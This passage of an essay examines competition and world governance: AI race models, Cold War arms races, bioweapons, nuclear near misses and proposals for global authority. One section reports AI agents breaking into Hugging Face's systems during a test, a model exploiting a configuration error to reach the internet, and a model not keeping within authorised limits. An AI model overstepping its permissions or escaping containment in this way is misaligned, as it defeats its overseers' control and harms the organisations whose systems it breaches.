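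In this model, hiding capabilities makes restraint harder because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices and responds. Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion because the teams in their model learn how strong a rival is but can't react to what it does. The newer model's assumption that rivals can react seems more realistic for governments and companies that deal with each other for years.

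Whether rivals stop racing also depends on how much they trust each other. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said a joint pause would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and model the problem. In their model, if each firm thinks its rival is likely to be the kind that never stops, both race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or never. Better monitoring can then make things worse for a while, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines the same problem between states, including the costs at which pausing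 would serve a state's own interest.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) concludes that a worse catastrophe does nothing to deter a race. We can see why with some invented numbers. Suppose a state's rival will deploy a dangerous AI whatever the state does, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent whoever goes first. Without a catastrophe, going first is worth 10 to the state and going second is worth 0. With a catastrophe, either choice is worth −D. Going first is then worth 7 − 0.3D on average, and going second is worth −0.3D. The difference is 7 however large D is, so going first is better for the state even if the catastrophe would end the world.

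The conclusion changes if the rival might hold back when we do. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of this, and that nothing is gained or lost if nobody deploys. Holding back is then worth −0.27D, which is better than going first once D is above about 233. Even a small chance that the rival will follow makes holding back the better choice if the catastrophe is bad enough. Tan contrasts his model with one by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which cooperation is stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way. It therefore matters whether rivals really are committed to racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that one state's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race.

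Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much a race speeds up AI development. He takes a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three companies go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, they take 18 months and face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the rule that best served their joint interests, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to about 4 per cent. If only one company followed the rule, the others would slow down only partway, and the risk would fall much less.

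Gan assumed the 18 months and the 75 per cent, so his model's results can't confirm them. Slowing down doesn't always help in the model, because each extra month gives safety research more time but also prolongs exposure to any dangerous systems that already exist.

### An experiment with people

There is little direct evidence on whether people behave as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development over several rounds. An unsafe choice paid more and moved a player 1.5 steps instead of one. It also raised that player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied the race, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

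The data did not support the predictions the researchers had announced in advance. Players made about as many unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the researchers found that an unsafe choice by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafe development in the next round. Players who were behind also seemed to take more risks, but this effect was much less certain, and its statistical significance depended on whether the analysis included first-round choices.

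In this game the risk fell only on the player who took it, while a catastrophe would hit both sides. If the risk were shared, players might be more careful, or they might feel less responsible. The experiment is still some evidence that people copy a rival's recklessness, even if they have no particular taste for risk.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, the United States was in an arms race against Soviet missiles that hardly existed. In August 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the predicted "missile gap". By September 1961, satellite photographs had led intelligence analysts to lower their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The true number was probably about four, while the United States had several dozen intercontinental missiles.

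Soviet deception helped create the false belief that the Soviet Union had more missiles than the United States. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, to make the United States overestimate Soviet strength. President Eisenhower doubted that this missile gap existed, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes, but he couldn't explain his doubts without revealing the flights. His silence helped the belief persist.

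The belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles led Eisenhower's government to speed up several missile programmes and agree to station shorter-range missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey. In February 1961 Kennedy's defense secretary, McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, but in March Kennedy still asked Congress to raise the planned number of Polaris missile submarines from 19 to 29 and to double the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. That autumn American officials announced that the United States was well ahead. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the following year partly to close this gap.

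This fits the experiment's finding that people respond to what they think a rival is doing. It also suggests that correcting a mistake about a rival may not stop the arms buildup that the mistake started. McNamara's later trouble with Congress over the number of Minuteman missiles suggests one reason, since by then many people wanted the missiles regardless of what the Soviets had.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

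President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but does not provide for inspections. Within about two years the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug company and secretly developed weapons. At its height the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people.

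In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas report that many people in the Soviet programme believed the United States had kept its own secret programme. The belief was false, but without inspections Soviet officials could not easily check it. Fear was probably not the only cause of the Soviet programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biologist, had persuaded the leadership that modern genetics could produce new weapons, and this also brought money to a science the Soviet Union had neglected.

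In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, wrote that one shift had removed a clogged air filter and the next shift didn't know it was missing. The government blamed contaminated meat, and the secret police took away the hospital records. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

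Anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person, so this accident could not have become a pandemic. But the programme also worked on smallpox and plague, which do spread. The case is good evidence that rivalry can lead a state to make something very dangerous to everyone, including its own people, and to hide the accidents that follow. The evidence that such a programme could cause extinction is much weaker. Even smallpox killed only about three in ten people who caught it, so the worry is more about pathogens that somebody might one day engineer.

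### Nuclear near misses

Fear of a surprise attack led both superpowers to keep weapons ready for immediate use. In January 1961 an American bomber on airborne alert broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One of them went through most of the steps needed to explode. A government engineer, Parker Jones, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a major catastrophe.

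False alarms were another danger. On 9 November 1979, the computers of the North American air defence command showed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into them. Officers checked the early-warning satellites and radars, which showed nothing, and called off the alert after a few minutes. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov judged that nobody would start a war with five missiles and reported a false alarm. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on clouds as launches.

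The best-known near miss happened during the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the exhausted captain wanted to fire the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. These accounts rest on memories recorded decades later, and they differ on how serious the captain was.

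It is hard to judge how near any of this came to war. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm. Suppose that a false alarm leads to war only if an officer passes it on, the commanders believe it and the leader orders an attack, and that each step has a 10 per cent chance. One alarm then has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a war, and 30 alarms have about a 3 per cent chance. But people are more willing to believe the worst in a crisis. If each step then had a 50 per cent chance, a single alarm would have a one in eight chance of causing a war. So most of the danger comes from false alarms during the crises that rivalry produces.

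### AI companies in 2026

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the rule that Armstrong and colleagues derived, in which how cautious a leader can be depends on the size of its lead. The change is good evidence that competition limits what a company is willing to promise, though it doesn't show that any particular model became less safe.

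OpenAI then slowed some of its work, which a simple race model would not predict. In July, during a test, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training. In September it paused training of its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that month that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably kept within its authorised limits in internal tests.

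These pauses were short. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after tightening its security and having teams of AI agents try to break out. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, reported that they had found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

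The pauses show that a company can stop despite competition. But OpenAI stopped after visible failures that could have brought lawsuits and new regulation, and it already had a strong model on sale. The race models mainly concern dangers that nobody sees until it is too late, which give companies less reason to stop.

Anthropic's next decision is therefore a better test. In November it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. He called it substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up about half its lead. The company had raised $81 billion by selling shares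 to the public less than two weeks before the announcement, and its share price rose by almost 16 per cent on the day it announced the delay. One day's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not punish the delay at once.

The delay is evidence that a company can show some restraint despite competition, but it is small compared with the general acceleration. WPXI also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it would have made in about 92 weeks at the earlier pace. The common rule in Gan's model would add 51 months.

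Critics of Anthropic think it is part of the problem. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that the company is racing towards superintelligence and leads others to race as well. Amodei (2026) partly agrees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but says a leading company can do more to pull others towards good practice. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. If he is right, a few weeks' delay by one company can reduce the risk very little unless others join it.

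### What rivalry may have prevented

The United States and the Soviet Union never openly fought each other, although they were enemies for more than forty years and had many occasions for war. Many scholars credit nuclear deterrence, the threat to retaliate so heavily that nobody would gain by attacking. Leaders on both sides acted as if they felt this threat. Kennedy and Khrushchev each made concessions to end the Cuban missile crisis, and neither government sent troops to fight the other over Hungary, Berlin or Vietnam.

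Deterrence has not prevented every clash. American and Chinese armies fought in Korea while the Soviet Union, which had the bomb, backed China. India and Pakistan fought in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. The long peace since 1945 may also owe something to trade, to the memory of two world wars or to luck. In 2018 the statistician Aaron Clauset found that large wars had been so irregular since 1823 that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before we could be confident that the pattern had changed.

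If nuclear deterrence works, it makes war rarer but much worse. For example, if the great powers would fight once every 50 years without nuclear weapons and kill 50 million people each time, war would kill an average of a million people a year. If a nuclear war would kill two billion, nuclear weapons save lives on average only if they bring the yearly chance of war below one in 2,000. They might do so, but anyone who also cares about the survival of civilisation will want the chance to be lower still.

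Rivalry has also produced some safety measures and useful science. American engineers developed coded locks to prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. In December 1962 the Pentagon official John McNaughton described the idea in a public speech, partly so that the Soviets would hear about it. At Camp Century, a Cold War base, the US Army drilled the first ice core to reach the bottom of the Greenland ice sheet, and scientists learned a great deal about past climates from it. Amodei describes a commercial version of this effect, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When people choose to work at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account and he gives no figures, but companies do compete hard for researchers.

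The last argument for competing is that falling behind can be dangerous. Britain would have been far worse off in 1940 if it had not tried to match Germany in fighters and radar. Amodei opposes a full pause in AI development partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, but he thinks that if China refused a deal and was determined to race, the United States should resume development, as slowly as it could without losing. The two disagree much more about how much time there is and whether a deal is possible than about whether losing would be bad.

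This argument is strongest when the rival is actually ahead or close behind, and would do great harm if it won. Both were true of Germany in 1940. But by 1944 Germany had dropped out of the race for the atomic bomb, and in 1960 the missile gap did not exist. A government that competes only when it would be dangerous to fall behind has to know what its rivals are doing, and rivals usually try to hide it.

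### How much a clean record proves

It is tempting to reply that states have competed with nuclear weapons since 1949 and that the worst has not happened. We can work out how much this should reassure us. If the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, then:

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one | Chance of one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
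| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 5% | 2% | 99% |

The record makes a 5 per cent yearly chance of nuclear war very hard to believe. But it favours 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent by only about two to one, so someone who started out thinking 1 per cent much more likely should still think it more likely. Humanity would probably get through the next century without a nuclear war if the yearly chance were 0.1 per cent, but probably not if it were 1 per cent. The record is even less useful for deciding whether the chance is below one in 2,000, as the invented case for deterrence required.

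The risk of extinction is also hard to judge from history, because any survivors will see a record without an extinction, however large the risk was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that this leads people to underestimate such risks. Other philosophers dispute the argument because our survival is still more likely if the risk was low. The argument also applies less to a nuclear war that left survivors, because they could look back on it.

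The chance of nuclear war has also probably changed over time. As China's arsenal grows, three large nuclear powers may soon have to watch one another instead of two. The record for newer technologies is much shorter. Seventy-seven years without a nuclear war are almost no guide to the risks from engineered diseases, or from AI systems that began breaking into other organisations' computers only in 2026.

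## Whether ending the competition would be safer

Even if states avoided nuclear war and engineered plagues for the next century, they would still be competing, and the competition could still lead to a future almost nobody wants. So even someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely might want to end the competition. But any authority strong enough to stop states from competing could also do great harm, with no rivals to restrain it.

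### What competition could do without a catastrophe

Assadi calls a future evolutionary when competition produced it and almost nobody would have chosen it. To tell whether a future fits, we have to imagine what the most powerful actors would have picked at the start if they could have decided together. If they could have agreed on a compromise that left everyone a little dissatisfied, the resulting future counts as chosen. Competition that people set up on purpose, such as an election, doesn't make a future evolutionary.

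Assadi's main example is the spread of farming, in which badly fed farmers displaced foragers by outnumbering them. Suppose that a valley can feed 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers. Even if hunger makes each farmer half as good in a fight, the farmers are as strong as 500 foragers. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming, until nearly everyone farmed. The writer Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody in the Stone Age could decide whether the world would farm, only whether their own family would.

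Bostrom described a more extreme version in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He suggested that music, jokes and conversation may have evolved partly because they advertise health and intelligence. Minds that ran on computers might prove their abilities with a certified test instead. Those that worked all the time would then earn more and copy themselves more often than those that kept their hobbies. In the worst case, minds would hand over so much of their thinking to specialised programs that nobody conscious was left, while the economy went on growing. Bostrom thought the only remedy might be a "singleton", a single authority over the whole world that could tax some ways of life and subsidise others. It would have to act before the minds that worked all the time became too powerful to tax.

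All this is speculative. Most people today have more freedom from competitive pressure than their ancestors did, but Assadi, drawing on the economist Robin Hanson, argues that this freedom may not last. An economy that grew by 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years would end up about 10⁸⁶ times as large, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so growth must slow long before then. If the population kept rising afterwards, people would get poorer until they had nothing to spare for anything that didn't help them survive. The weak step in this argument is the assumption that the population would keep rising, since birth rates in most rich countries are now too low to replace the people who die. Groups that have many children could eventually outnumber the rest, but only if most of those children stay in the group and have large families too.

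### Three conditions that could prevent it

Assadi says that a world government, strong coordination between states, or a strong advantage for defenders could stop competition from determining the future.

A world government could ban practices that help a group compete but that people don't want. States might create one gradually by giving international bodies the power to use force, or one state might conquer the others. Assadi imagines a country whose economy suddenly starts growing much faster than the rest, taking it from about 15 per cent of world output to 95 per cent. Its rivals would probably foresee this. If its output grew by 10 per cent a year relative to everyone else's, it would need about 49 years, long enough for them to build nuclear weapons. A working defence against nuclear missiles could make conquest possible much sooner if only one state had it.

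Strong coordination would let states keep their independence and still hold back together. Assadi's example, taken from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s its fishers limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved one spot every day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. The fishers enforced the system themselves, which was fairly easy because anyone who found another boat at his spot knew who had cheated.

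States can hide their cheating much better. In 2015, contestants in the Underhanded C Contest, which rewards programs that look innocent but contain a trick, had to write software to check whether an object was a real nuclear warhead before a country got credit for dismantling it. The winning program accepted objects that contained very little nuclear material, so a country could have taken apart fakes and kept its weapons. Better technology might make promises easier to check, but Assadi thinks it is far too early to be confident that it will make cheating harder to hide rather than easier.

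A society with a strong enough defence could ignore its competitors. The Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean remained hunter-gatherers partly because, for most of history, farming peoples could not easily reach them. Some still live this way on North Sentinel Island. Ships can reach it easily now, but Indian law forbids outsiders to approach, so the islanders depend on a stronger state's restraint. Some futurists hope that the distances of space will one day give defenders an advantage again.

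### How likely an unchosen future is

Assadi shows how to turn the three conditions into a probability but gives no figures. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a world government is 40 per cent. If there is no world government, the chance of strong coordination is 30 per cent. If there is neither, the chance of a strong defensive advantage is 20 per cent. Then the chance that all three are missing is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 34 per cent.

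He treats this as a lower bound on the chance of an evolutionary future, because even a world government might fail to control competition. The figure leaves out the possibility that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. A 10 per cent chance of that would lower the bound to about 30 per cent.

The calculation may be wrong to assume that competition always leads somewhere unwanted when all three conditions are missing. Sweden built railways out of fear of war, and most Swedes gained from them. If states that treat people well also tend to win, competition could produce a future that people would have been glad to choose. Someone who saw a one-in-four chance of this would have to lower the 34 per cent to about 25.

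Assadi also says that anyone who dismisses the possibility must hold a set of very confident beliefs about the future. The beliefs about the three conditions are very confident when combined, but none has to be extreme on its own. A person who gave each condition an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones failed, would get a bound of less than 1 per cent.

### Whether an unchosen future would be bad

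Hanson is the best-known defender of such a future. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he imagines an economy run by emulations, computer copies of human brains. Competition pushes their wages down to roughly what it costs to run them, and they spend most of their waking hours at work. Hanson expects most of them to find their lives worth living anyway, as busy people without much money usually do. He also notes that our ancestors would have disapproved of much of how we live.

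The blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing Hanson's book, worried that employers who can copy minds could probably also edit them, and that competition would reward whoever removed the parts that didn't help with the work. Hanson's case depends on the emulations staying recognisably human, so it is little help in judging a future in which this editing went on for centuries.

The history of farming gives some support to both. Farming left most people hungrier and sicker for thousands of years, but it also made cities, writing and modern medicine possible. Someone judging it in 3000 BCE would probably have called it a disaster, though many people today would not.

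Much of the disagreement is about what to compare the future with. Dafoe calls the danger that competition will permanently prevent humanity from achieving most of what it could have "value erosion". Even a fairly pleasant future that nobody chose could be an existential catastrophe compared with the best possible one, though it might be acceptable if the standard is whether people are glad to be alive. Assadi leaves the question open, but he doubts that what helps a group compete is always good.

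### Bostrom's case for surveillance and enforcement

Bostrom later gave a more urgent reason to want a stronger world authority. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We can't put a ball back, because nobody knows how to un-invent a technology.

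To show what a black ball might be like, Bostrom asks what would have happened if anybody could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew how hard a bomb would be to build. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few organisations can produce. If glass, metal and a battery had been enough, governments might have tried to close every physics department and confiscate all the glass, but Bostrom thinks many cities would still have been destroyed.

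Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states can't reliably stop every individual from committing a terrible crime, nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation if they could. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, more than 1.2 billion today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He set this threshold well short of extinction because he thought such losses would already justify drastic measures.

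Ordinary policing would not be enough. If one in a million of the world's roughly six billion adults wanted to destroy a city and could do it with household materials, there would be 6,000 such people, and police who stopped 99.9 per cent of them would still miss six. Every country would also need police this good, because one careless state could shelter people planning attacks on the others.

Policing individuals does not prevent dangers that states create. A new weapon might give a decisive advantage to whichever side strikes first, or a profitable industrial process might do enormous damage to everyone else. Bostrom thinks the world would need an authority that could make states obey to deal with these dangers. He lists four possible ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restrict technology, reduce the variety of human motives, create extremely effective preventive policing, or create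 effective global governance. The Next Web (2019) called the list terrifying. In Bostrom's most detailed example of preventive policing, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI systems watch the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious.

Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, and he doesn't say that the surveillance would be worth it all things considered. He also allows that a later invention could close a vulnerability. For example, a vaccine that companies could design and deliver within days would make an engineered virus much less dangerous. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance. The hypothesis is a good reason to watch for inventions that make mass killing easy, but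 a much weaker reason to build worldwide surveillance before anyone has found one.

### Whether a world state is coming anyway

Wendt (2003) argues in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* that a world state will eventually form, in which case the question would be what kind to prepare for. In his account, people and groups want others to recognise them as equals with rights, and those who don't get this recognition fight for it. As long as states live in anarchy, weapons keep improving and the fights become more destructive, which pushes states to limit the fighting.

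Wendt expects five stages. States begin without limits on war, then recognise each other's sovereignty, then come to expect to settle disputes peacefully, and then promise to defend one another against aggressors. Each of these arrangements is unstable because a powerful state can still opt out and attack. The process ends only when a common authority can enforce everyone's rights. In a draft of January 2003, Wendt guessed that this would happen within 100 years, though he said his argument did not depend on the date.

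Wendt's world state could be much looser than today's states. Countries could keep their own armies, cultures and local politics, and no single person would have to lead it. It would need a binding procedure for making decisions about organised violence and enough force to carry them out. He thought the European Union was already not far from this on a regional scale.

The trend Wendt cites is weaker evidence than it looks. By one estimate, there were 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BCE, and there are fewer than 200 today. If the number kept falling at the same average rate, it would take about 2,000 more years to get from 200 to one. The number of states has also grown recently. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because colonies wanted recognition and got it by becoming separate states. Wendt could answer that new states will eventually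 want an authority that protects their independence. But the desire for recognition has so far broken up empires at least as readily as it has united countries.

Wendt compares the process to a kitten, which becomes a cat without trying to unless something stops it. We know this about kittens because we have seen millions of them grow up, but there is only one international system and, as he acknowledges, nobody has seen it finish developing.

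### How much safer a united world would be

In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a paper from the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, Jebari and Adler (2025) use Wendt's argument and others like it to argue for optimism about extinction risk. They discuss the view that humanity is passing through a few unusually dangerous centuries, after which the risk will fall for good. The philosopher Toby Ord has put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. If the risk stayed at that level, the chance of a catastrophe within 1,000 years would be 84 per cent, so people who expect a very long future need some reason to think the risk will fall.

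Jebari and Adler draw on theories of international relations that describe how the competition could end. Some realists concluded after 1945 that nuclear weapons would force states to accept a common authority. Liberals expect trade, international institutions and democracy to bind countries together until war becomes almost impossible, and Wendt expects a world state. Jebari and Adler call any of these outcomes a "world system of governance". They argue that it would make great-power war less likely, end the arms races that lead states to neglect safety, and help countries cooperate on pandemics and the climate. It would also make some protective technology safer to build. The astronomer Carl Sagan warned that a system for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also be used to push one towards it, so countries that distrust each other might be safer without such a system.

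The philosopher David Thorstad doubted that unity would help so much. He argued that the United States, with about 4 per cent of the world's people, already has a strong reason to prevent their extinction, and that a world state representing everyone would have a reason only about 20 times as strong. Jebari and Adler reply convincingly that a world state would be safer mainly because it would have no rivals to race against, however much or little it cared about preventing extinction.

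Jebari and Adler's prediction that such a system will emerge is less convincing. The theories forecast different things for different reasons, and Mearsheimer and other realists expect anarchy to continue. Mearsheimer argues that oceans prevent any state from dominating the world, and Jebari and Adler reply that modern weapons cross oceans easily. He also claims that states will refuse to submit to institutions that serve the strongest among them, which Jebari and Adler don't answer in any detail. They cite the rise of world trade from about 25 per cent of output in 1972 to 63 per cent in 2022. However, the share of people living in democracies has recently fallen, which counts against the liberal forecast.

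They also don't estimate how much unity would reduce the risk. If unity halved the risk Ord estimates, to one in twelve per century, the chance of a catastrophe within 1,000 years would still be 58 per cent. To keep that chance below 10 per cent, unity would have to cut the risk to about 1 per cent per century. Because they discuss extinction, their case doesn't cover a world government that kept humanity alive under permanent tyranny.

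### A tyranny with nothing outside it

The economist Bryan Caplan described this danger in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Totalitarian states have often softened after their leaders died. Stalin's successors released more than a million prisoners within months of his death in 1953, and China began to open its economy two years after Mao died in 1976. Freer countries also helped, because they showed people under totalitarian rule a better way to live, and because a government that fell too far behind them risked military defeat.

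A world government would have no neighbours to fall behind. Assadi reports that Caplan thought it could stagnate safely and might even prefer to, since its officials would find it easier to forbid all change than to work out which changes threatened them. Hanson raises a related worry about institutions without competitors. Firms, legal systems and software tend to decay with age, and healthier rivals can now replace them, but a decaying world government would have no rival ready to take over.

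Some technologies that could let humanity choose its future would also make tyranny last longer. Assadi suggests that very long lives would let leaders pursue the same aims indefinitely, and that AI systems could keep a society's values from drifting. Caplan's hope depends on dictators dying and their successors wanting something different, which a dictator could use either technology to prevent.

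Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance of a totalitarian world government arising in the next thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. He put the chance at only 0.1 per cent if the number of countries didn't fall, and at 25 per cent if it fell to one. He admits these are guesses, but we can use them to see how much a world government would have to reduce other risks to make up for this one.

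| Catastrophe risk per century in a divided world | Risk over 1,000 years | Risk over 1,000 years if unity halves the rate |
|---|---|---|
| One in six | 84% | 58% |
| 1% | 10% | 5% |

In the first row, unity removes about 26 percentage points of risk, roughly as much as Caplan thinks it adds. In the second, it removes only 5, and even eliminating every other danger wouldn't offset the added risk of tyranny. The comparison treats all these disasters as equally bad and ignores any overlap between them. But it suggests that someone who accepts Caplan's guesses should want a world government only if the divided world is extremely dangerous.

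North Korea complicates Caplan's argument. Its rulers have handed power from father to son twice, even though South Korea, next door, is far richer and freer and speaks the same language. Having neighbours therefore doesn't guarantee that a tyranny will end. It does limit the harm, because the other eight billion people live under other governments and tens of thousands of North Koreans have escaped.

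### Power divided between republics

The political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks that anarchy and a world state are both dangerous, and that people can avoid both. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he draws on the old republican idea that nobody is safe from unchecked power, whether a neighbour or a ruler holds it. He proposes that republics restrain one another through shared institutions that none of them controls.

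His main historical case is the United States between 1787 and 1861. The member states kept their own governments and militias, and the federal army was small. Yet the states didn't treat each other as foreign enemies, because the constitution bound both them and the central government. The first 70 or so years support his argument, but the union then broke down in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. Slavery was an unusually bitter cause of conflict, but a world union would include disagreements just as deep.

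Jebari and Adler explain that, for the nuclear age, Deudney wants states to demobilise their most destructive weapons, separate the authority over them and slow down their use. For instance, states could store warheads far from their missiles and require several independent bodies to agree before anyone fitted them. This would prevent any single government from using the weapons quickly, without giving a central ruler control of them.

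A hypothetical example shows why dividing authority can work. Suppose that any three of five bodies can authorise an action, and that each body independently has a 1 per cent chance of falling into dangerous hands. The chance that at least three do so is about 1 in 100,000. If each body independently has a 90 per cent chance of responding properly in a real emergency, at least three will respond about 99 per cent of the time. Requiring all five would make misuse even rarer, but the emergency response would succeed only 59 per cent of the time.

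These figures depend on the bodies failing independently. A single political movement could win over several of them, or one powerful state could bribe or threaten the rest. Restraint between republics also wouldn't cover China or Russia, since neither is a republic in Deudney's sense. A ruler who accepts no limits at home has little reason to accept them from abroad, unless he fears the weapons more than the inspectors.

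### When the protector is the danger

A police force that could stop any individual from building a bomb could also stop any opposition party from meeting, and nobody has a reliable way to give a government only the first ability. Bostrom suggests that a global authority might keep some nuclear weapons in case a state tried to break away. If a large region then rebelled, the result could be a nuclear civil war. Civil wars can be as deadly as wars between states. The Taiping Rebellion, which began in southern China in 1850, probably killed more than 20 million people.

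Governments have also killed enormous numbers of people without a war. Between 1959 and 1961, tens of millions of Chinese starved after Mao's government forced farmers into communes and took too much of their grain. Officials who feared punishment reported harvests that didn't exist, so a famine like this could happen without bad intentions. A world government would rule far more people and have no outsiders to check its figures. A coup against it would also offer the plotters more power than any coup in history, and AI might let them carry it out with only a few helpers.

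Supporters of a world government can answer that national governments already have dangerous powers, and that constitutions have often kept those powers in check. This is a fair reply if the world government only inspects weapons plants, but a much weaker one if it records everybody's conversations, because people would then find it hard to organise against it once it began to go wrong.

### Which mistakes each world can survive

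Suppose ten countries must each decide whether to adopt a new technology or policy. Each has a 10 per cent chance of choosing wrongly, and so does a world government that decides for all of them.

| | The damage stays in one country | The damage spreads to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate states | One country ruined, on average | 65% chance that all are ruined |
| One world government | 10% chance that all are ruined | 10% chance that all are ruined |

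Dividing the world into separate states is far safer when the damage from a mistake stays within one state. If one of ten countries goes wrong, the other nine will probably survive to help or replace it. Vietnam's army drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia in January 1979, after the regime had killed well over a million people in less than four years. Separate states also make it easier to recover from missed opportunities. When the Chinese court ended its great ocean voyages in the 1430s, no other ruler in China could continue them. Columbus, by contrast, went to Spain after the king of Portugal turned him down.

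When one mistake can ruin everyone, having more decision-makers means more chances of making it. A divided world could not recover from an engineered plague that killed nearly everybody, whichever country's laboratory it came from. A united world would be less likely to make this mistake, unless its leaders were more careless than the average government, but it might never recover from choosing the wrong leaders.

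This favours giving a common authority control over the few technologies whose damage would be global and irreversible, and leaving states to decide almost everything else. How limited such an authority could stay depends on the technology. Inspectors can track plutonium by watching a modest number of large plants. A dangerous virus might need only a small laboratory, so inspectors would have to watch far more places. They would have to watch everyone if somebody found a weapon as easy to make as Bostrom's bomb of glass and metal.

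## What follows for governing powerful technologies

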